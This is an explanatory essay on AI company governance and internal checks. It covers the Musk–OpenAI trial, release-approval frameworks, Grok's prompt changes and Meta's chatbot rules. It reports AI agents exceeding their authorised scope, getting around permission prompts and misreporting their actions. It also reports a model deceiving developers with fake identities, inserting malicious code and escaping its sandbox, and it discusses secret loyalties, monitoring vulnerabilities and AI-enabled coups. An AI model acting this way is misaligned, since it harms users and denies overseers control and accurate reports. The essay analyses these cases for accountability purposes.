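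Musk asked for as much as $150 billion to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure. OpenAI said it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and accused Musk of using the suit to help his company xAI after he failed to get control of OpenAI in 2017.

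The trial began in Oakland, California, on April 28, 2026. Altman's honesty mattered because the claims depended partly on what he and Musk had told each other. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury, "If you don't believe him, they cannot win." He also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who said a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled people about it, even if the product turned out to be safe. Schizer, who had charged Musk's side at least $300,000, had no firsthand knowledge of the events and based his opinion on the assumption that Molo's version was true.

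Jurors also heard unflattering evidence about Musk. Witnesses said he had a hot temper and lacked the technical knowledge to oversee AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Altman said his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died while controlling it, and Musk suggested that control might pass to his children. Musk did not give an unqualified yes when asked whether he was completely trustworthy, according to Cai and Seetharaman of Reuters.

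On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft. Goldman reports that the time limit for suing was three years. Such a period usually starts when a plaintiff knows, or should know, about the harm. OpenAI had created its commercial subsidiary in 2019, five years before Musk sued, and he had known about plans for one since 2017.

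The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, whether Altman had lied to anyone or whether Musk was the more truthful of the two. Headlines that called the verdict a vindication of Altman overstated it. Musk also exaggerated when he wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", because no court has found that.

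Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on such an appeal had been reported by early December. The appeal would be hard to win, because when the limitation period began is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. The judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. Even a successful appeal would probably lead to more proceedings on Musk's claims rather than decide whether they were true.

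### What the board controlled and what could leave

In 2023 OpenAI's directors controlled its name, code and models and could choose the chief executive, but nearly all the people who knew how to improve the models could leave to work for a competitor the next day.

Microsoft was an unusually attractive destination for OpenAI's employees. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied the company's computing power, and held rights to its technology that would have let employees continue much of their work at Microsoft. At Google, they would have had to start again with other code. OpenAI's directors could keep the existing models, but they couldn't stop Microsoft from using its rights or make investors pay for new models.

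An employee who left alone would have given up valuable stock and a good job. If everyone left together, the stock would lose most of its value whether or not any one person stayed. Signing the letter therefore became less risky with each new signature, especially after Microsoft's offer. Signing also didn't commit anyone to leave immediately. The threat could work as long as the directors thought the employees might carry it out.

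A director who cared only about OpenAI's mission faced a gamble. Let *A* be the value to the mission of taking Altman back, *B* the value of a company that survived without him, and *C* the value of a collapse. If *B* is larger than *A* and *A* is larger than *C*, the director should hold out only if the chance of survival is greater than

(*A* − *C*) / (*B* − *C*)

Suppose taking Altman back is worth 1, a surviving company without him is worth 2, and a collapse is worth 0. The director should refuse to take him back if the company's chance of surviving without him is above 50%. If most of the staff would continue their work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit board over them, a collapse might harm the mission and so be worth less than 0. If it is worth −0.5, the chance of survival has to be above 60%.

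These numbers are invented, but they show why Toner's reported remark was not absurd. OpenAI's collapse might have served the mission if it slowed a dangerous technology, but probably not if the same team moved to Microsoft. By Monday, most of the staff were threatening to leave, and it was hard to believe that OpenAI had even a 50% chance of surviving without Altman.

### Would fuller reasons have helped?

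The board's public statement was short, which left others to explain the firing. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Farrow said Altman told investors that the board had fired him over something vague. Employees had no evidence to compare with his account, and many of them had worked with him for years.

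Murati's testimony is the best reason to think a fuller explanation would have helped. She had supplied most of the material in Sutskever's memo, yet she said she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". She may have wanted the board to correct Altman's behavior without dismissing him, or she may have changed her mind when she saw how the dismissal was affecting the company. Either way, the directors had made her interim chief executive without securing her support. If she had publicly defended their decision, fewer people might have signed the letter.

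Publishing the memo would have been risky, though. It would have exposed Murati as a source, and reporters would soon have found that Sutskever hadn't checked much of it. Altman could have answered each episode separately, and most of them look minor alone. Farrow and Marantz needed 16,000 words to explain why they might matter together, which would have been hard to do during a few days of crisis.

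In 2026, investors, employees and directors can read much of the evidence that the old board kept private, and Altman is still chief executive. This suggests that many people with a stake in OpenAI can hear these complaints and still prefer to keep him. It doesn't prove that the evidence would have failed to persuade people in 2023, because Altman's position is much stronger now that OpenAI is far more valuable and he has worked with a new board for three years.

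Better preparation would probably have helped the directors more than a longer statement. Before voting, they could have had a law firm check the complaints, heard Altman's answers and found a successor whom the staff respected. They could also have waited until Thrive had bought the employees' shares, which would have removed one reason to sign the letter. Each step would have taken time and increased the chance that Altman found out, which Sutskever thought would end the effort. Keeping the plan secret allowed the directors to hold the vote but left them with few allies afterwards.

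### The same dismissal today

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, still chooses the commercial company's directors. If most of the Foundation's own directors lost confidence in Altman, they would have more ways to act and more to lose than the board that dismissed him.

| Step | November 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering complaints | An executive sent three directors a memo by disappearing email | Staff can use an anonymous hotline; two Foundation directors have no vote on the commercial board |
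| Stopping a dangerous release | The board had no separate safety committee with power to halt it | A safety committee can halt the release without dismissing anyone |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The nonprofit's board did it directly | The commercial board would do it; the Foundation could replace directors who refused |
| Keeping the staff | Microsoft offered jobs to about 770 people | Microsoft or a competitor would have to absorb several thousand |
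| Keeping investors | Thrive's share purchase valued OpenAI at about $86 billion | The March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion |
| Ending the crisis | Directors agreed on their own replacements in days | Directors could still resign, but major changes to the Foundation's rights require 21 days' notice to two attorneys general |

The safety committee could order a delay while Altman stayed in office, so a dispute about one release is now less likely to threaten his job. This power would not have resolved the 2023 dispute, which was about whether directors could believe him. If the committee gets false information, it may approve a model it should have stopped.

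To dismiss Altman, the Foundation's directors would first have to agree to do it, and many of them also sit on the commercial board and have publicly supported him. They would then face the same threat of staff leaving, though perhaps on a smaller scale, because no company could easily hire everyone at OpenAI in a weekend. But losing a few hundred researchers could still do great damage, and Anthropic, Google and Meta could all afford to hire them.

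OpenAI also buys computing power from more companies now, so Microsoft alone would have less influence over the outcome. But a crisis would frighten more suppliers and investors than in 2023, and many would press for whichever solution calmed customers fastest. A fall in OpenAI's value would also reduce the value of the Foundation's stake. Its directors would need better evidence than secondhand screenshots to justify accepting that loss to the attorneys general.

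## How a leader's decisions reach the model and its release

A board can dismiss its chief executive, but it rarely decides how a chatbot should answer a question about immigration or when a new model goes on sale. Other people carry out the chief executive's wishes on such matters, and some of them can refuse more easily than others.

### From a wish to a model's answers

Suppose a chief executive thinks the company's chatbot lectures its users too much. The slowest way to change it is through staffing and resources. He can put someone who agrees with him in charge of training, or move computing power from safety testing to new features. A board approves the overall budget but seldom its division among research teams, so only a few managers need to cooperate. The choice shows up in hiring plans and computing allocations, which outsiders rarely see. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after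 the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports one exception from August 2026, when OpenAI accepted that new monitoring of its models would add about 20% in computing overhead.

He can also change the training targets. After a model has learned to predict text, staff score its answers and train it to produce more answers like the best ones. Whoever writes the scoring guidelines decides which answers count as best. Such a change is hard to keep secret because many engineers and graders have to carry it out, and it leaves behind guidelines, graded examples and test results. In February 2025, Business Insider reported, citing internal documents, that xAI had told the people grading Grok's answers to watch for "woke ideology".

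The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a deployed model receives before each conversation, is much quicker to change. Anyone with the right access can edit it in minutes. Company rules determine whether a second person must approve the edit. Software normally records who changed what and when, but the public sees that record only if the company publishes it.

Safety thresholds determine how much protection a dangerous model needs before release. A chief executive who wants to lower one openly usually has to change a public document. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days. Leaving the threshold alone and interpreting the test results generously would be easier. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*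 (2026) acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

The release date is the most visible decision. Companies usually publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, on the same day. Fortune (2025) found that xAI had released Grok 4 without one, although the company said it had tested the model internally. xAI published a card about six weeks later. Governments sometimes try to influence timing too. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

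### Who approves a release

All five large American developers have published rules for releasing models that might cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. xAI's framework (2026) took effect on June 30. The table uses the 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, one of twelve such policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

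| Company | Words on who decides | Who that is | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations" | Sam Altman or someone he designates | The internal Safety Advisory Group recommends; a board committee oversees |
| Anthropic | "the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer" (an earlier version; both still decide) | Dario Amodei and the officer | The board and the trust must approve in one special case |
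| Google DeepMind | "the appropriate governance function" | No person or body named | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Meta | "a leadership team" | No person named | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed |
| xAI | Proceeds if the risks "are determined to be acceptable" | No person or body named | "Risk owners" for particular risks |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic identify an individual whom a court or a journalist could later ask about the decision. Elon Musk presumably has the final say at xAI, since his votes give him control of its parent company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticized the companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking "clear decision authority". A review of Google DeepMind's latest version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called its new governance section thin. That section promises clearly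 defined responsibilities but does not specify them.

OpenAI's rules require the most useful record, a written account of why staff consider a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. If the model later causes harm, investigators can compare what happened with that account. In the European Union, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks, though a subsidiary's directors seldom have much power to resist the parent company.

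Since April 2026, Anthropic's trust has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers, the company announced. The trust can therefore learn more about a dangerous model than before. But two months earlier, version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) presented as an improvement in transparency and accountability, had dropped the commitment to pause training whenever safeguards weren't ready.

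These frameworks deal with catastrophes. OpenAI, for example, counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A chatbot that insults people or repeats its owner's opinions can stay below every threshold.

### Grok's prompts and Musk's opinions

In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without approval and that xAI had removed it. He also said that Musk was not involved, and no public evidence contradicts his account.

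Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m., that had bypassed its review process. It never named the person responsible. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims about violence against white farmers, which is a reason to suspect him, but an employee who wanted to please him could also have made the change. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

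The evidence that Musk influenced Grok is stronger for July 2025. In June he publicly complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and asked users for "politically incorrect" facts to train it on. On July 4 he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Within days, its published prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X.

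xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness and apologized for "horrific behavior". It explained that a software update had activated old instructions for 16 hours, including one to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct. They also told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and some of those were extremist. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

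Musk demonstrably set the direction, but nobody has shown that he wrote or approved the instructions, or that he wanted antisemitic posts. Two months earlier, xAI had promised that reviewers would check every change to the prompt. Either the reviewers missed these instructions or they didn't object to them. In its apology, xAI did not identify who had approved the update.

Grok 4 came out the next day. The programmers Jeremy Howard and Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it search X for Musk's posts before answering. In Howard's test, 54 of Grok's 64 citations were about Musk. Willison found no instruction to do this in the prompt. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had looked for what the company or Musk had said because xAI built it. This explanation is plausible, and it means an owner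 can influence a model's answers without giving any order. xAI wrote a new prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. A hidden loyalty trained into the model would be much harder to detect than a line in a prompt, which engineers can delete once they find it.

### Measuring the political shift

Musk had some reason to think Grok leaned left. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to 30 political questions, and published the results in May 2025. On average, respondents rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's.

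The New York Times tested how the prompt changes affected Grok, using 41 questions from survey researchers at the University of Chicago. Between May and July, Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. This mixed result suggests that the prompts were a clumsy way to make Grok agree with conservatives, if that was the only aim.

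One of Grok's answers can be traced more directly to Musk. On July 10, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called this "idiotic" in a post and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low fertility rates, one of his long-standing worries. His post doesn't show who edited the prompt, but the promise, the timing and the new answer make coincidence unlikely.

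That month, the testing company Promptfoo also compared Grok 4 with other leading models on about 2,500 political statements. Grok was to the right of most of them but left of center overall. It took extreme positions more often than the others and was harsher on Musk's companies. Musk can evidently change particular answers quickly, but he had not made Grok's answers consistently match his views.

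### The sexualized images of early 2026

In late December 2025 X gave users an easy way to edit other people's photographs with Grok, and many used it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued unsuccessfully, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

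Musk answered some of the early bikini pictures with laughing emojis. On January 3 he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. X limited image generation to paying users on January 9, and about five days later said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Musk said at the time that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. He argued that Grok acts only on users' requests and refuses illegal ones, and that if someone tricks Grok, the company fixes the fault.

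CNN reported, from an unnamed source, that in a recent meeting Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three members of xAI's small safety team left around that time. If the report is right, he had pressed for fewer limits in general, but that does not establish that he approved this feature knowing how people would use it. His public posts are better evidence for a narrower claim, that he knew about the bikini edits well before the company blocked them.

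Regulators reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and the European Commission followed on January 26. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. In February, French prosecutors searched X's Paris office and summoned Musk to a voluntary interview as part of a wider criminal inquiry. Apart from the French summons, these actions targeted companies. A regulator can fine X or xAI for failing to assess a risk without finding out who decided to skip the assessment.

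xAI's current framework would probably not have prevented the episode. The version of xAI (2025) in force at the time covered malicious use and loss of control. The June 2026 version adds harmful manipulation, but its main categories still don't include sexual images of real people. It also lists system prompts among xAI's safeguards, which is only reassuring if someone can refuse a bad change to them.

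### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe sexual acts to a child during role-play. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was real, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them.

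The document did not show that Mark Zuckerberg had read or approved it. More evidence about him came out in January 2026, in filings from New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta. The state's attorney general alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. According to notes of a February 2024 meeting, he wanted the rules to emphasize choice and be less restrictive than staff had proposed. An employee wrote in a message that colleagues had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge had refused, "stating Mark decision".

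These are other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted. In his favor, according to one message in the same records, he thought Meta should block explicit conversations with younger teenagers and stop adults from having romantic chats with characters under 18. Meta cited that instruction and accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking". Together, the records support the claim that he resisted some safeguards, particularly parental controls, but they don't show that he approved sensual conversations with children.

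The staff who asked for parental controls in 2024 were free to object but had no power to delay the product. Meta announced the controls in October 2025, after journalists, senators and a state attorney general had become involved, and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within the tasks it was authorized to do and whether it reported its actions truthfully, according to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

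Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. An agent rewarded in training only for finishing its task may learn to get around a password prompt or a missing permission that should have made it stop and ask. If it then misreports what it did, it is especially dangerous, because its user won't know to undo the action.

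Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI dropped the model the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Jackson thinks this is unlikely, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems.

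But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Its agents had already broken into an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. Few businesses would want a new agent that was more likely to exceed its instructions. The sacrifice may also have been temporary, since *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the decision as a delay, and OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6.

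The bar was not very high in absolute terms. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had found that it carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In these simulations, the model created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

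Researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1, and Jain explained the decision. It is not publicly clear whether the final decision was made by Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, which has the power to halt a release. The case shows that safety staff at OpenAI can successfully oppose a launch date. It would be stronger evidence of a working check if someone had stopped the model over Altman's objection. A published account of who decided would be useful, given the disputes over safety approvals before his 2023 dismissal.

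### When one person's order helps

Direct command is most useful when a system is already doing harm. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it also had early evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. An order to stop should not have to wait for a quarterly board meeting. But a leader who can stop anything may choose not to. Musk could have ordered an end to the bikini edits on the first day, but X took about three weeks to stop them.

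A company can make it easy to stop a release without making it easy to launch one. Suppose, as an invented example, that each reviewer recognizes a dangerous model 70% of the time. If one person decides alone, 30% of dangerous models get through. If three reviewers judge independently and any of them can stop a release, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, get through. If all three must agree to stop a release, about 66% get through.

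Giving each reviewer a veto delays more safe models. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of safe models, independently of one another, they delay about 27% of them, compared with 10% for a single reviewer. A company might reasonably accept the extra delays for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but not for a new voice feature.

The reviewers also have to be independent. If two of them follow the chief executive, requiring three signatures is no safer than requiring one. Several departments approved Meta's chatbot rules, so multiple approvals are not a sufficient safeguard. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That protects employees from retaliation, but the officer is also one of the two people who approve releases. Staff at xAI who disagree can resign, as some did,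 but the company can still release the product without them.

Jackson would give the final decision to governments, because current practice relies on "the good intentions of companies that have every reason to behave recklessly". An outside regulator would not owe its job to Musk, Altman or Zuckerberg, but it would depend on the company for most of what it knew about the model. A government can also have its own reasons to want a model released or its answers changed.

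## What happens to internal checks when AI does the staff's work

Outsiders learn what happens inside an AI company mostly from its employees. The chief executive also needs those employees to carry out decisions, and any of them can refuse, leak or resign. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, now do some of the employees' work, and each task they take over may remove a person who could have objected.

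The idea is much older than AI. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked where a tyrant would get enough eyes to spy on his subjects if they didn't lend him their own. Suppose an order needs *n* people, and each has a chance *p* of refusing or exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an order needs 20 people to carry it out, and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 88%. If obedient AI agents replace 17 of the 20, that chance falls to 27%. These numbers are invented, and an objection doesn't always stop an order.

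### What staff protests have achieved

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 a much smaller group held sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 employees and kept the contract. In February 2025 it dropped its weapons promise. Staff can evidently stop a project when thousands of them object and the company would struggle to replace them, but the company's concession may not last.

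Employees don't always use this power against their leader. OpenAI's staff used it in 2023 to bring Sam Altman back.

The largest recent appeal by AI workers was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,171 people have signed. When the letter appeared in July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that most signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down later, though some coverage, such as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstated the request.

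They also made no demands of their employers and didn't threaten to resign. They argued that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed, so the letter wasn't a protest against management. It shows that staff can speak publicly about the risks of their work, but not that they could stop a particular project. The signatories warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, the work that gives many signatories their bargaining power.

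### Three ways to need fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They focus mainly on governments and armies, but each of their three risk factors could arise inside an AI company.

A company's AI workforce could be openly loyal to one person. This might require only ordinary account settings, if the agents obey whoever has the highest permissions. A chief executive who wanted to move computing power away from safety testing could then tell the agents to do it, without having to persuade or replace a manager who disagreed.

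Automation could also strengthen a board. AI agents can't threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A board that controlled the passwords and the computing contracts could dismiss a chief executive and keep much of the company's capacity to work, provided the agents took their orders from the company and not from the chief executive personally.

Another risk factor is a secret loyalty, which means that an AI system has been trained to covertly serve one person's interests. A leader could arrange this with help from a few people who have access to training, and the model would behave normally in tests. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Users caught Grok looking up Elon Musk's posts because they could see its searches, but someone planning a secret loyalty would try to leave no such evidence.

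The last is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Companies use new models internally before they release them. A leader could restrict a new model to a few trusted colleagues and use it to plan strategy, influence officials or find weaknesses in other organizations' computers. The rest of the staff could hardly object, because they wouldn't know what the model could do or how the leader was using it.

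Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems, and applying rules against misuse to a company's leaders as well as its customers. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI could not affect all of those uses.

### How much of the work agents do

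In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users spend $23,000 a day on agents, and that OpenAI still regards people as central to AI development.

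OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September, gives a better idea of what people still do. The company's research staff were using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, though that figure measures running time, not useful output. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model. They had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding months.

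So OpenAI's leaders can't yet do without their researchers. But the success rates measure how often agents complete tasks, and the strength of the internal check depends on whether anyone would notice a bad order. Agents do best at monitoring training runs, where a person might otherwise spot an unexplained change. OpenAI also reported that fewer researchers were coming to the sessions where colleagues helped them fix their experiments, and that one team had stopped holding the sessions. Asking an agent for help instead saves time, but it means researchers no longer have to explain their projects to a colleague.

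The best outside evidence about Anthropic comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

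The estimate depends on which data are used. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Evidence from code points in the same direction as METR's main figure, since Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

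Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said on November 10 that it had, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

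A company could double its speed and still have just as many people who can object. It matters more how many people must approve a change to a model's training and how many others would see it, but neither company has published those numbers. They could fall quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

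### Who could switch off the safeguards

If agents replace the people who might refuse, one answer is to train the agents to refuse. Anthropic tries to do this through its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. The January 2026 version compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the person is using a fair process, remains accountable to courts or elections, and acts openly.

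Copies of one model don't make independent decisions, so 17 agents count as roughly one decision-maker. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of refusing a whole plan. With the three remaining people from the earlier example, the chance of an objection is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 93%, which is higher than with 20 people. If the leader can replace the model with one that always obeys, the chance drops back to 27%.

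Anthropic's management could make that replacement. Claude isn't supposed to resist retraining, and the constitution doesn't fully apply to some models that Anthropic trains for specialized uses. If a model refused, a leader could also switch to a less restricted one. Something similar happened for innocent reasons at OpenAI in August, when security rules limited work on its Astra model. OpenAI found that growth in computing for other models offset about 85% of the reduction in computing for Astra.

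Refusal is also the only one of the three human options that Claude has. It can't resign, and Anthropic has told it to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust its judgment about when to report. That is a sensible precaution against false accusations, but it means that the person who gave the order may be the only one who learns of a refusal.

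Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, are public, so outsiders can compare a model's answers with its rules and notice when the rules change. Either company can still rewrite its rules, but publication makes it harder to do so without outsiders noticing when customers use the model. It does little for a model that only a few insiders can use.

Audits can find problems that published rules don't reveal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only the access a customer would have, failed. The goal had nothing to do with loyalty to a person, and nobody knows how well the methods would detect a loyalty that a skilled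 developer had tried to conceal.

A company can therefore make an audit ineffective by limiting what the auditors see. METR was to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. That reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up research are commercially valuable. But METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions, and this risk gives any invited auditor a reason to soften its criticism.

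Logs of what people tell agents to do and of every change to training would help if several people could read them. The person who administers a log can usually turn it off or delete entries, so a copy should go to people who don't report to the chief executive, such as a board committee. Monitoring can also fail by accident. Bot Mutiny notes that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents until July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected working systems.

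Whistleblower laws are harder for a company to disable, because only legislators or courts can change them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected AI company employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing critical safety risks. They are protected if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities or to certain people in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

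Most engineers aren't covered by this protection because they don't do that kind of work. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so an engineer who found a secret loyalty in a model might struggle to show that it qualified. California's general law protects workers who report other illegal acts, but training a model to favor the company's founder may not be illegal in itself. These laws protect only human employees, and they become less useful as fewer people see what the company is doing.

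### Rivals, courts and the need for a lead

Even a company whose staff never disobey has competitors and has to obey courts and governments, which together are a strong defense against an open attempt to seize power. A state can arrest a chief executive or cut the electricity to a data center, and rival companies could give the state comparable AI to defend itself.

Courts and regulators are less effective against conduct they don't know about. In the lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta, much of the best evidence came from employees' journals, messages and testimony. AI agents may leave fuller records than people do, but the company decides how long to keep those records unless a law or court order requires otherwise. Courts and regulators therefore depend partly on employees as witnesses, and automation may replace those employees.

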